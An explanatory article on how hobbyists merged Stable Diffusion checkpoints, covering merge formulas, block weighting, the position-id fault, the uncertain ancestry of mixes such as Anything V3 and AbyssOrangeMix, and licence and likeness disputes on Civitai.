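# Stable Diffusion checkpoint merging and the model mixes shared on Civitai

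## How Stable Diffusion users began merging checkpoints, 2022

Checkpoint merging creates a new image generator from existing ones. A user takes two or more files of model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), combines them number by number, usually as a weighted average, and saves the result as a new model. This requires no images or training, and an ordinary home computer can do it. Hobbyists began merging checkpoints of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, in September 2022. They called the results merges or mixes, and within a year mixes were among the most widely used open image models.

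Users could merge checkpoints only because the model's weights were public. Stability AI put Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download on 22 August 2022. In its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company recommended version 1.4 of the weights and said the model needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, which a good gaming card had. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use and had to accompany every copy. DALL-E, a rival model from OpenAI, ran only on that company's servers. A week after the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the crucial difference was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing".

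Stable Diffusion was a single file, called a checkpoint, with about a billion weights. The weights belong to three networks that work in sequence. The text encoder, CLIP, turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers. The U-Net starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by those numbers, until a small compressed picture is left. The image decoder, part of a network called the VAE, expands the compressed picture into pixels.

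Anyone with the file could also train it further. A user who wanted anime characters trained the model on a few thousand anime pictures, which adjusted its weights and produced a fine-tune, another complete checkpoint with the same layout and slightly different numbers. Fine-tuning takes a collection of pictures, hours on a strong graphics card and some skill, but sharing the result only requires an upload. Users posted their fine-tunes on Hugging Face, a general repository for machine-learning models, and on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, so a newcomer could soon collect checkpoints that were each good at something different.

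Many of these users ran their checkpoints in the Stable Diffusion web UI, the program through which merging first reached a large audience. It was free, had a browser interface, and was maintained by a pseudonymous developer, AUTOMATIC1111. The oldest line of its README, *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), dates from the day of the release, and its credits include thanks to an anonymous user of the message board 4chan for the first interface script.

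### The first merger

A contributor named moorehousew wrote the web UI's merger and offered it as pull request 1066, a pull request being a proposed change to a shared code base. A copy of the repository, *Stable Diffusion web UI (with a DirectML patch)* (2022), dates the work to 25 September 2022, about five weeks after the model's release. The function that AUTOMATIC1111, in *Merge pull request #1066 from moorehousew/master*, accepted into the program runs to fewer than forty lines of Python. It works like this:

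1. The user types the names of two checkpoints, A ("to") and B ("from"), and sets a slider between 0 and 1. The slider starts at 0.3.
2. The program loads both files. Each is a long list of tensors (grids of numbers), and every tensor has a name that marks its place in the network.
3. The program goes through the names in A. Where a name contains the word "model" and B has a tensor of the same name, it blends the two grids number by number and writes the outcome over A's.
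4. It copies in any "model" tensor that only B has, then saves everything as a new file with both parents' names in its title.

The function's test for the word "model" in tensor names excluded very little, since the tensors of all three networks have it in their names. The function therefore mixed the text encoder, the U-Net and the decoder at the same ratio. It did not check whether two tensors with the same name had the same role.

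The first merging tool recorded a merged checkpoint's parent models only in its file name, which did not include the merge ratio. By October, users could enter a custom name and leave out the parents' names too.

On 27 September Bernard Maltais replaced the text boxes with a dropdown list. A day later dfaker (2022) posted a separate script that could also blend two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. Another script, by eyriewow, blended two 3.76 GB checkpoints in about 8.6 GB of graphics memory and could run on the CPU instead. According to SourcePulse's *merge-models*, eyriewow adapted the code partly from the web UI and partly from wise-ft, research software for averaging a fine-tuned model with its original. Artists had also blended earlier image generators. In *StyleGAN network blending*, Justin Pinkney described users mixing copies of StyleGAN, an older generator,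 and traced the idea to the paper on ESRGAN, a network for enlarging pictures.

In an essay on model merging for the newsletter Interconnects, Jacob Morrison and a colleague quote a Reddit commenter who said that so many people merged models "because it's easy". The commenter recalled that early blends of anime models with the base model had produced artistic effects that neither model could produce alone, and complained that nine in ten of the later merges were impossible to tell apart.

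### One weight, worked through

The default method, weighted sum, combines checkpoints A and B as (1 − α)A + αB, where α is the share given to B. If a weight is 0.20 in A and 0.60 in B, then at the default α of 0.3 the merged weight is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32. The program does this for each of the roughly one billion weights, using the same α.

The first merger also offered a method named "Sigmoid", which replaces α with α²(3 − 2α) before blending. For α = 0.3 this gives 0.09 × 2.4 = 0.216, so the merged weight is 0.20 + 0.216 × 0.40, or about 0.286. An "Inverse Sigmoid" option followed within weeks and shifted α in the opposite direction, changing 0.3 to about 0.363 and the merged weight to 0.345. Because every weight gets the same altered α, a Sigmoid merge at 0.3 is exactly a weighted sum at 0.216, which a user could have reached by moving the slider. Both options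 soon disappeared.

### Adding what a fine-tune learned

In a weighted sum, increasing B's share reduces A's. A user with a good general model and a watercolour fine-tune might want to add the watercolour style while keeping all of the general model, which no slider position allows.

The change titled *add an ability to merge three checkpoints* got around this by introducing add difference, A + α(B − C), where C is the base that B's maker fine-tuned. The formula adds the effect of that fine-tuning to A. If C's value for the example weight is 0.50, fine-tuning moved the weight by B − C = 0.10, and with α = 1 the merged weight is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. From 18 October 2022, the web UI's README described the merger as taking "up to 3 checkpoints", so the method was available by then.

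In *Investigating the Influence of Each U-Net Layer with Model Block Merge #1*, the developer bbc-mc reported users' complaints that the shares in add difference no longer added up to 100% and that the method might just be breaking models. The shares do still add up to 100%, because C enters with a share of −α. The worry about breaking models has some basis, though. Add difference can produce weights outside the range of all three models, whereas a weighted sum with α between 0 and 1 always stays between its parents. If a user adds several differences one after another, nothing in the formula keeps the weights near values that any training run has produced.

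Users almost immediately applied the new method, add difference, to inpainting, which means redrawing a masked part of a picture so that it fits the rest. The company Runway had published a version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting, which the web UI supported from 21 October 2022, but it drew in the plain style of the base model. Users who wanted to repair anime pictures needed an anime inpainting model, and few people had the means to train one. With add difference, they could make one by subtracting the base model from the inpainting model, which left the inpainting ability, and adding the result to any fine-tune. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Model Merging Examples*, a guide for a later interface in which users wire processing steps together, gives the formula as (inpaint_model − base_model) × 1.0 + other_model.

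There was one snag. An inpainting U-Net has to take in the mask and the surrounding picture as well as the noise, so its first layer has nine input channels where an ordinary one has four, and the two grids cannot be added as they stand. In October 2022 ntrpnr (2022), in *Merge inpainting model (theta_0) with non-inpainting model (theta_1)*, patched the web UI to treat that layer separately. The user had to choose the inpainting model as A, and the patch blended only the leading channels and left the rest of A's layer alone. (It blended three channels, one short of the four that the models share, apparently a slip in counting.)

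The slider caused lasting confusion because its meaning varied between versions and programs, so a reader can't rebuild a model from a description that gives only a ratio of 0.3. In the September version, 0.3 meant 30% of B. By the time add difference arrived, the program was subtracting the slider value from one before blending, so 0.3 gave 30% of A and 70% of B, and the example weight came out at 0.48 instead of 0.32. For add difference, 0.3 still meant 30% of the difference. AUTOMATIC's later change, *allow baking in VAE in checkpoint merger tab*, used a single multiplier M for both formulas, with a higher M giving more of B. *Model Merging* (cmdr2, 2023), in the guide to the interface Easy Diffusion, defined a 5% ratio as 5% of A and 95% of B.

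### Which checkpoints will merge

The parent models must share an architecture because merging combines weight arrays of the same shape. cmdr2 told users to merge Stable Diffusion 1.4 models only with 1.4 and 1.5 models, 2.0 models only with other 2.0 models, and 2.1 models only with other 2.1 models. Versions 1 and 2 use different text encoders, and the U-Net layers that take the encoder's output as input have different shapes.

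A common ancestor also matters, because the units inside a network have no fixed order. Swapping two of them, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Two networks that began training from different random numbers will therefore keep similar features in different places, and averaging them weight by weight mixes unrelated features. According to *ZipIt!*, a paper on merging dissimilar networks, earlier researchers rearranged one network to match the other before averaging. One hobbyist applied a method of that kind to Stable Diffusion in *Merge Stable Diffusion models without distortion*.

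Most users never had to think about whether their models' features lined up. Their anime and photographic models both descended from Stability AI's checkpoint, and fine-tuning had changed each only slightly, so the features were still in the same places. Morrison and a coauthor add that models with the same starting point tend to stay in one region of good solutions, where weights in between those of two models also work.

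### A ratio for every block

Using one α for the whole file gives only crude control. A user who blends a photographic model into an anime model to improve anatomy also gets photographic faces. The developer kohya_ss proposed varying α with depth in the U-Net in a Japanese article, and bbc-mc implemented the idea as an extension for the web UI.

The extension divides the U-Net into 25 blocks. Twelve input blocks (IN00 to IN11) shrink the picture and gather information from it, one middle block (M00) follows, and twelve output blocks (OUT00 to OUT11) build the picture up again. Each block has its own slider, and a separate setting, base_alpha, covers the text encoder. The recipe for the anime mix AbyssOrangeMix2, for example, gives the photographic parent a share of 1 in IN00, falling to 0.1 in IN05, then 1 from IN06 to IN11, 0 from M00 to OUT05, and a share rising from 0.1 in OUT06 to 1 in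 OUT11. Under that recipe, the example weight, 0.20 in A and 0.60 in B, would become 0.60 in IN00, 0.24 in IN05 and 0.20 in M00.

To choose the 25 block weights, users needed some theory of what the blocks do, and they built one from test pictures. The fullest version is *Merge Block Weight Magic Codex 1.0Beta*, a Chinese guide by four pseudonymous users, including AIbedo0 and "a novice dog". According to the guide, the IN blocks control composition, with the low-numbered blocks affecting small shapes and the high-numbered ones large shapes. The OUT blocks control rendering, with OUT00 to OUT03 affecting fine detail and brushwork, OUT04 to OUT07 the look of the main figure, and OUT08 to OUT11 overall colour. In their best demonstration, the four users transferred a wax-crayon style to an anime model. The block-weighted merge kept the anime model's composition and a strong crayon texture,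 while a plain half-and-half merge weakened the crayon. A recipe for repairing hands worked on the pictures they first tried, but one of them then found that it failed on others.

bbc-mc had tested the blocks in another way, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. A first attempt to switch a block off by filling it with ones failed, as it had to, because a layer full of ones adds its inputs together and does not pass them through. bbc-mc then multiplied the weights of one block at a time by 0.75, which made 25 weakened models, and drew the same prompt (an anime girl in school uniform) from four random seeds with each. Weakening any block from IN01 to IN11 hardly changed the composition. Weakening M00 changed clothing and details. From OUT04 upwards the pictures began to fall apart, the face first.

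The two accounts agree that the blocks around OUT04 and OUT05 matter a great deal for faces. They conflict on composition, which the Chinese guide assigns to the blocks that made little difference in bbc-mc's test. The two experiments measure different things, though. The guide replaces a block with a working one from another model, which shows what a merge would carry over. bbc-mc's test shrinks a block's weights, which damages the block, so the collapse in the OUT blocks may show only that they tolerate damage badly. The guide's method is better for finding out what a merge transfers, but its evidence is a few hand-picked pictures.

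Both sides were modest about the results. bbc-mc called the work an amateur's struggle, and AIbedo0 and colleagues admitted that some users thought block merging "uncontrollable mysticism". A later set of Japanese notes, 雑に学ぶComfyUI's *モデルのマージ*, concludes that the blocks do seem to matter but that nobody knows why the method works. Its writer knew of no proper study of each block's effect.

Users had little theory to guide them and needed fast trial and error, which the SuperMerger extension made possible. Earlier tools wrote a file of several gigabytes for each attempt, whereas SuperMerger keeps the merged model in memory, generates an image immediately and saves the model only on request. The documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Supermerger Web UI*, which acknowledges scripts by kohya and bbc-mc, describes image grids that step through a series of ratios and a mode that picks block weights at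 random. SuperMerger's developer later split the blocks into more than 600 parts, but doubted in *Elemental Merge* that a human could handle so many and advised saving this method for final adjustments. Xynon and Xerxemi automated the search for weights in their own version of bbc-mc's tool. Block weighting has outlasted the web UI's peak popularity, and ComfyUI has a component that sets a separate merge ratio for each block of a Stable Diffusion 1.x model.

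SuperMerger also kept a numbered log of every merge and had an option to write the recipe into the saved file. Checkpoints from ComfyUI contain the whole workflow that produced them. Both methods record much more than the bare file name of September 2022.

### The position-number fault

Merging had a defect that took users some months to track down. The text encoder reads a prompt as 77 slots, and the version 1 checkpoints store the slot numbers, 0 to 76, as a tensor of whole numbers. These numbers are labels that training never changes, but the merging tool blended them like everything else because the tensor's name contains the word "model".

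Averaging two position labels of 76 should give 76, but the merger works in decimal fractions, which introduces small errors. In Anything V3, a popular anime model, the last label had become 75.9975. When the web UI loads the file, it converts the labels back to whole numbers by dropping everything after the decimal point, so 75.9975 becomes 75 and two slots have the same number.

The fault could make a model ignore parts of the prompt. A January 2023 guide, *Skip/Reset CLIP position_ids FIX*, gives the example "smile woman sleepy". A damaged model might leave out the smile unless the user raised the weight of that word to 1.5, and possibly even then. The guide credits bbc-mc with the original research. Its evidence for the effect on pictures is limited to a before-and-after comparison of one mix, but anyone could check for the fault by printing the tensor and seeing whether it contained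 the integers 0 to 76 in order.

The fix was to restore the correct position numbers. bbc-mc's extension had a setting that reset them, and a user could repair a finished checkpoint by merging it with itself with that setting on. SuperMerger included a similar option. AUTOMATIC's later merger skipped the position numbers, and ComfyUI leaves them out when it combines text encoders. Skipping them prevents new damage, but the merged file takes its numbers from model A, so any damage already in A carries over to the new mix.

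## The popular mixes and what is known of their ancestry, 2022–23

In October 2022, the same month the web UI gained add difference, someone stole the source code and anime image model of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and images, and the files soon circulated online. The stolen model was a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had the same layout as the free checkpoints, so anyone with a copy could merge it with them.

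Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, responded with takedown notices under American copyright law. On 12 November it complained to Google about notebooks (scripts that run on Google's servers) that distributed the leaked checkpoints, according to copies of the complaints in a Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. On 30 November Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained some of the company's server code, along with 23 copies made by other users. The company wrote that it had now caught the same user twice. Such notices can remove a file or a link, but they are much less useful against a mix, because the stolen weights contribute only part of each number in a file with a new name.

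In August 2024 the company itself released the old weights, NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*, for research and personal use. The release contains only the U-Net and the VAE, so users take the text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It is subject to both OpenRAIL-M, which came with the base model, and Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0, which forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. The release also gave outsiders an official copy to compare with any mix they suspected of containing the leaked weights.

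### Anything V3

Anything V3, an anime model that spread in late 2022, drew most of this suspicion. Many users got it from the Hugging Face page of Linaqruf, a pseudonymous model maker who had only re-hosted it and later regretted doing so.

By then other people had copies and depended on them. In *What happened*, starwarrior reported that the page's description was empty and the model's pictures had changed. Another user pointed to a preserved copy elsewhere, and starwarrior then decided that a missing VAE was probably the cause. anujn, who had built a workflow around a variant that Linaqruf had removed, asked for it in *Please bring back the better VAE model?* and got a link to the same preserved files. *anything-v3-1* contains two successors that Linaqruf also uploaded, version 3.1 with a repaired text encoder and VAE, and version 3.2 with further training. In July 2026 the original was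 still available to users who agreed to share their contact details.

Anything V3 was certainly a merge, since only a merging tool could have produced its damaged position number. JosephusCheung, describing a rival anime model in *ACertainThing*, also understood Anything V3 to be several models merged "in just the right way". Neither the damaged number nor this account identifies the parent models.

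The evidence that Anything V3 was made partly from NovelAI's leaked model is circumstantial. Other makers took it for granted. One described a new anime mix as having an Anything V3 base with most of the NovelAI model removed. A shared setting also hints at the link. NovelAI trained its model on the output of the text encoder's second-to-last layer, so users have to set "CLIP skip" to 2, and JosephusCheung recommends the same setting for ACertainThing, an imitation of Anything V3. But this setting became common among makers of anime models, and anyone could train that way without using the leaked model.

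A throwaway account posted the complaints to Google in a thread on Linaqruf's page as proof that Anything V3 was illegal. The complaints concern notebooks that shared NovelAI's own files, so they add no evidence on this point. Other users called the post spam and said that Anlatan had sent Linaqruf no notice.

JosephusCheung disliked Anything V3 for other reasons, considering it so overfitted that it added unrequested, often similar details and made a poor starting point for further training. The model was popular because it turned badly written prompts into attractive pictures. JosephusCheung opposed all merging as having "no scientific principle", but released ACertainThing because people wanted a model of that kind. The user nomadoor, in notes on *ACertainThing*, partly agreed, writing that perhaps one should not simply praise a model for making nice pictures from careless prompts, and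 that merges of that time mostly had no basis. But nomadoor added that later makers knew roughly what each layer affected and could mix with intent.

The maker of EimisAnimeDiffusion, another anime model, could not confirm whether it contained NovelAI's leaked weights. Asked by a user who wanted to keep the leaked model out of further fine-tuning, the maker replied that the leak was not the base but might have come in through models merged later, and that they had forgotten which models those were. The maker planned to use only Waifu Diffusion, an openly released anime fine-tune, for the next version, but put this off because remaking the model would be expensive.

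### AbyssOrangeMix

AbyssOrangeMix belongs to OrangeMixs, a set of anime and semi-realistic mixes. SourceForge, a directory of open software, credits the set to WarriorMama777 and describes it as widely used among AI artists in Japan. It lists all the models as merges, so any training was done on the models that went into them. WarriorMama777 was unusually open about method, publishing detailed recipes with instructions for tools such as SuperMerger.

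SourceForge lists neither a release date nor any parents for AbyssOrangeMix, so the maker's word is the only source for both. The recipe for the second version includes a photographic parent. This mix also faced an accusation about NovelAI. In the thread *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, ryuuusyutumodelleaked cited against it the complaint sent to Google on 12 November 2022, and WarriorMama777 closed the thread. As with Anything V3, the complaint is not evidence of what the mix contains.

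### DreamShaper, Realistic Vision and Juggernaut XL

For the most popular general-purpose models of 2023, it is hard to tell how much of each came from merging and how much from training.

DreamShaper, by the Civitai user Lykon, is based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it dates from October 2022 at the earliest. *Stable Diffusion Models*, a beginner's guide from Stable Diffusion Art, describes it as fine-tuned for a portrait style between photography and computer graphics.

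Realistic Vision, by SG_161222, has the same base. Stable Diffusion Art recommends its fifth version for realistic people, objects and scenes. *AnimateZero* (December 2023), a paper on turning still-image models into video generators, tested its method on seven checkpoints from Civitai, including Realistic Vision V5.1 and Anything V5. The paper lists each one's name, style and web address, but labels all seven "checkpoints" and doesn't identify which were merges or which models went into them.

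Juggernaut XL, by KandooAI, builds on Stable Diffusion XL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. This base model is larger than version 1.5 and generates images at 1024 × 1024 pixels instead of 512 × 512. The evidence of training is stronger for Juggernaut XL than for the other two models. Stable Diffusion Art calls it well fine-tuned and credits its range of styles to training on diverse, high-quality images.

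These descriptions deserve some caution. Stable Diffusion Art gives two ways of making a custom checkpoint: further training on a new set of pictures, and DreamBooth, a technique that teaches a model one subject from three to five images. The guide mentions merging only later, as something readers can try themselves. It also describes Anything V3 as "trained with anime images" and gives its base as Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the model was a merge and any share of NovelAI's weights would descend from 1.4. Its description of DreamShaper as fine-tuned therefore doesn't rule out a good deal of merging. The guide names no parents for any of the three models.

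Readers who followed the guide's merging lesson made more checkpoints of partly unknown ancestry. Its example blends equal parts of Anything V3 and F222, a model known for photographic portraits, so the new checkpoint has one parent of unknown composition. Users could make this merge in a few clicks in the web UI of the time.

### How ancestry compounds

SweetTooth, an anime mix from 2026, has a much better record than any of these. Mythspire, in *SweetTooth V1 (merge)*, gives the recipe for its U-Net as 70% of one intermediate mix and 30% of another, each of which is a 60/40 blend of two published models. A model's share of the final mix is the product of the shares along the way:

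| Parent | Share of its intermediate mix | Share of that mix in SweetTooth | Share of SweetTooth's U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| One Obsession | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| WAI-illustrious | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| SweetPoison | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The text encoder and the VAE come from CopyCat alone. Mythspire reconstructed even this recipe from notes and from data stored in the checkpoint, and does not guarantee that a rebuild would match the original exactly.

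The four parent models were themselves made from earlier models. Mythspire includes credits from CopyCat's lineage, and the merge used the 21st version of One Obsession and the 17th version of WAI-illustrious. If CopyCat were an even blend of two older models, one of them unrecorded, 21% of SweetTooth's U-Net would have no known source, even though Mythspire had documented every step correctly.

To answer the questions people ask about a mix, such as whether a certain artist's work or a certain person's photographs went into it, a reader must trace its lineage back to the training images. Merging itself uses no images, so the reader has to follow each parent back until every branch ends in a checkpoint that somebody trained, and then find out what that person trained it on. If one model's recipe is forgotten, nobody can trace that branch further, either for that model or for any later mix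 that includes it. For example, the maker who claimed to have removed most of NovelAI's model from Anything V3 listed six further merges, but gave only a question mark in place of two of the models.

Block weighting complicates the sums further. *aichan pick*, a collection of models from the Korean forum Arca.live, includes the recipe for a mix called Treebark:

1. Start from Anything V3 and add 0.2 × (animefull − animesfw). NovelAI's leaked models circulated under these names, and the difference between them is roughly what the full training set taught beyond the tamer one.
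2. Add the whole of the difference between a model called Gape60 and animefull.
3. Merge the result with the photographic Basil Mix, block by block.
4. Add 0.2 × (SXD v1.0 − Stable Diffusion 1.5).

The 25 block weights in step 3 are identical to those in the AbyssOrangeMix2 recipe, so makers evidently copied ratios from each other as well as models. Basil Mix's share averages 52% across the blocks, but the average is misleading because the share is 100% in eight blocks, which removes everything from the first two steps, and 0% in seven. Anything V3 is absent from some parts of Treebark and dominant in others. Another mix in the same collection starts from the third AbyssOrangeMix and adds several LoRAs, small add-on files that each carry one style or character. Each LoRA adds its own training images to the mix's ancestry.

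### Reading a recipe from the weights

When the notes on a merge are lost, it may still be possible to work out the recipe from the weights. Very few recipes can account for a great many weights at once, although many can account for any single weight. For example, a merged weight of 0.32 could be 70% of 0.20 plus 30% of 0.60, or any number of other blends.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool built on this principle for the language models on Hugging Face, where records are no better. It cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parentage.

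The tool doesn't need the whole model. From each sampled grid of weights it reads 32 runs of 16,384 consecutive numbers, about half a million in all, and it picks their positions by a rule that depends on the grid's role, layer and size. It therefore samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. For a language model with seven billion weights this means downloading 100 to 300 MB where the full file has about 15 GB. Because a merge blends the parents number by number, the sample from the merged model is the same blend of the parents' samples:

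y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here y is the merged model's sample, x₁, x₂ and so on are the candidate parents' samples, and the α values are their shares. The tool searches for the shares that minimize the squared error.

A direct fit fails because fine-tunes of one base are almost identical, so it can hardly distinguish the candidates and its output is noise. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the shares to add up to 1. The fit then uses each model's difference from the base, as add-difference merging does, and differences from separate training runs tend to point in unrelated directions.

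In a two-weight example, the base model's values are 0.50 and 0.10. One fine-tune changes only the first weight, to 0.60, and the other changes only the second, to 0.30. The merged model has 0.57 and 0.16. The first weight has moved 0.07 out of a possible 0.10, and the second 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the first fine-tune's share of the merge is 70% and the second's is 30%.

Adding another candidate nearly always improves a fit a little, even if the candidate is unrelated to the model. The tool therefore reports a merge only if the blend removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The margin is narrow, since a model that is only a sibling of one candidate reaches about 25%.

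In a test of 13 language models with well-documented origins, the tool ranked the right parent first every time, and it gave no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir also tested it on merges with published recipes. The maker of Monarch-7B had combined three models at 36, 34 and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1%. However, it did not classify the model as a merge, because the merging method had randomly discarded part of each parent's changes and the blend removed only 21.9% of the error. The maker of NeuralPipe-7B had varied the ratio from layer to layer, much as in block-weighted merging. The tool's estimates for the attention layers followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999.

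The third case matters most for the image mixes. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. When Monarch-7B was among the candidates, the tool gave Monarch-7B a share of 100%. When the list had only more distant ancestors, the tool spread the shares among them and put 44% on one grandparent, shares that match no recipe anyone used. The tool did not classify that result as a merge, but the user has to supply the right candidates to get a usable answer, and the maker of EimisAnimeDiffusion had forgotten which models those were for that mix.

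All these tests used language models, and the results may not carry over to Stable Diffusion mixes, although the arithmetic should. Weighted sum, add difference and block-weighted merging are all exactly linear within each grid of weights, which makes them easier to undo than the method behind Monarch-7B. The mixes' ancestry is a harder problem, because the fit needs parents whose changes from the base are distinct, and popular anime mixes were often blends of each other. Two of Monarch-7B's parents were already so alike that the tool gave a warning that their shares were barely distinguishable, and parents that both contain a large share of Anything V3 could cause the same trouble. Old checkpoints may also have disappeared, or survive only in file formats that the tool does not read.

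The weights NovelAI released in 2024 are the most important candidate parent for Anything V3. A fit against them would be a far better test of ancestry than the CLIP skip setting, provided that the model's other parents could be found and included. Without those, a share attributed to NovelAI might really come from another anime model with similar training.

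## Disputes over licences and people's likenesses, 2023–26

A mix is subject to its parents' licence terms, and those terms can conflict even when the maker names every parent. This happened with ChilloutMix, a photorealistic mix from 2023. In the model's card, which survives in a Hugging Face copy titled *Chilloutmix*, the maker lists three parents: Basil Mix (the photographic mix also used in Treebark) and two models by the user twilightBOO, both with "PoV Skin Texture" in their names.

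*PoV Skin Textures*, one of the two skin-texture models, descends from Dreamlike Diffusion 1.0, a fine-tune that Dreamlike published under its own version of OpenRAIL-M. Dreamlike let teams of ten or fewer people sell the images, but required its prior permission to run the model, or anything derived from it, on a website or app that earned revenue or took donations. Anyone could redistribute the weights if they kept the same restrictions, so the terms appear in the card for *PoV Skin Textures* and again in the card for ChilloutMix, which gives no terms for the other skin-texture model.

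In the thread *Sublicensing Dreamlike Diffusion*, another maker wanted to put Dreamlike Diffusion into a mix and thought it inefficient for every larger commercial user to email the company for permission. The reply, evidently from Dreamlike, was "Sorry, nothing will change."

Basil Mix's terms changed after its release. Its maker, nuigurumi, uploaded the weights on 4 January 2023 (nuigurumi, 2023, *basil_mix*). The page's licence label was "openrail" until 16 April, when nuigurumi changed it to "other". For a while the card said only that a licence was in progress. nuigurumi then limited the model and its derivatives to non-profit use, and later specified that "derivatives" included images and merged models. nuigurumi also added a Japanese summary of the terms, which rules out all commercial use, including on the supporter sites Fanbox and Patreon.

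| Terms | Selling images | Running the model on a paid site | Sharing a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | Allowed | Allowed, with the limits on use passed on | Allowed, with the limits on use passed on |
| Dreamlike Diffusion 1.0 | Teams of up to ten | By agreement only | Allowed, with all restrictions passed on |
| Basil Mix, later terms | By agreement only | By agreement only | Non-profit only |

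A studio of five people could sell its ChilloutMix pictures under one parent model's terms but not under another's. The ChilloutMix card doesn't include any terms from Basil Mix, possibly because ChilloutMix's maker downloaded Basil Mix while it was still labelled "openrail".

### Whether new terms bind old copies

The original licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to use the model, make derivatives and distribute them. If nuigurumi had released Basil Mix under that text, anyone who downloaded it before 16 April could go on using, merging and sharing that copy, and newcomers could get the old terms by copying the file from an earlier downloader. One clause requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, but nuigurumi had changed the terms and not the weights.

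The weak point in this argument is that "openrail" on Hugging Face is a tag an uploader picks from a list, and it does not identify one exact licence text. The card for the Dreamlike-based skin-texture model has the same tag directly above Dreamlike's much stricter terms, and the ChilloutMix copy has a similar mismatch. A court would have to decide what nuigurumi meant to grant, and the early downloader has a good case only if the tag was all that nuigurumi had posted.

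Dreamlike and nuigurumi could impose stricter terms on their own versions than those of the base model. CompVis let the maker of a derivative attach "additional or different license terms", provided that the original limits on use stayed in place. Those limits forbid, among other things, breaking the law, exploiting minors, and defaming or harassing people. Some users wrongly argued that, because the base model's licence allowed commercial use, no maker could forbid it.

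A merge is a derivative under almost any reading of the licence, which covers all modifications and any model made by transferring patterns of the weights. But the licence classes images as output, in which the licensor claims no rights, so nuigurumi departed from the base licence by counting them as derivatives. Such a condition probably could not bind someone who only buys a picture and has never agreed to any terms.

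These changes also confused people who used other mixes. In the thread *AOM3, AOM3A2 and AOM3A3 use BasilMix or Chilloutmix?*, Lute-Hende reported that ChilloutMix had itself gone non-commercial and asked whether people could still sell images made with the third AbyssOrangeMix. The answer depended on which of the two photographic models that mix contained, which Lute-Hende had asked at the start of the thread.

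### Copyright in the weights

All these terms assume that the weights are lawful to share, and courts have disagreed about that. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a case that the photo agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, holding that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training because the weights did not store them. A week later a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. OpenAI's language models had memorised the lyrics and would reproduce them in response to simple prompts, and the court treated the memorised text in the weights as a copy. Both were first-instance rulings, which higher courts can overturn. In August 2024 a federal judge in California had let artists pursue a similar claim against Stability AI, but decided only that the claim was plausible enough to go ahead.

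The London reasoning would protect a mix as well as its parent models. Under the Munich reasoning, protection would depend on whether a user could still get a particular picture out of the merged weights. Averaging the weights might make a memorised picture unrecognisable or leave it intact, so a rights holder would have to test the mix itself.

### Permissions on Civitai

Civitai added its own permissions. On a model's page, the uploader could choose whether others might use the model without giving credit, sell its images, run it on a paid generation service, share merges that contained it, or sell the model and such merges. Another setting controlled whether a merge could have different permissions from its parent. These settings were easier to read than a licence, but the merging tools didn't check them, so they didn't prevent anyone from merging a downloaded checkpoint.

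Makers gained more control by restricting access to the file. Civitai let each uploader decide whether people had to log in to download a model. In February 2025 it also began letting makers offer a model only through the site's own image generator, with no download (*Introducing Usage Control*, 2025). This protected a maker's wishes far better than a tick box, because users can't merge a file they can't obtain. It also meant that users could not download and modify these models as they had Stable Diffusion in 2022.

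In June 2024, Civitai temporarily banned models derived from Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI's new base model, along with models trained on images it generated. Civitai said the licence was unclear and feared that Stability AI might gain too much power over what users made. Stability AI then revised the terms. Under its *License Update*, commercial use was free except for businesses with yearly revenue above $1 million, which needed a paid licence.

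From 31 July 2025, Stability AI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexually explicit content. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site had to remove the company's core models from its generator. The OpenRAIL-M licence on older models does not ban sexual content as such, and the rights it grants are irrevocable, so makers had a practical reason to keep building on those models.

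### What a mix supplies and what an add-on supplies

ChilloutMix was also part of a dispute about people's faces. Its maker promoted it for realistic sexual images and recommended using it with an embedding for a Korean type of face. An embedding is a very small file that adds a new prompt word to the model without changing the checkpoint's weights. The maker had used this embedding in every sample picture, so the faces that advertised ChilloutMix came partly from the embedding.

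That suggests mixes and LoRAs play different roles. The mix supplies convincing skin, bodies and lighting, and can make a realistic face that isn't any real person's. To depict a particular person, a user normally adds a LoRA trained on photographs of them. If this is right, most files made to depict real people should be LoRAs.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected the records of every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models of identifiable people. It found 34,439 models with almost 15 million downloads in total, and 80% had the LoRA tag. The paper does not break down the other 20%, so some of those may be checkpoints with a likeness built in. A LoRA can't generate images without a checkpoint, so photorealistic mixes may have contributed to many of the resulting images, but the download figures don't show which checkpoints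 people used.

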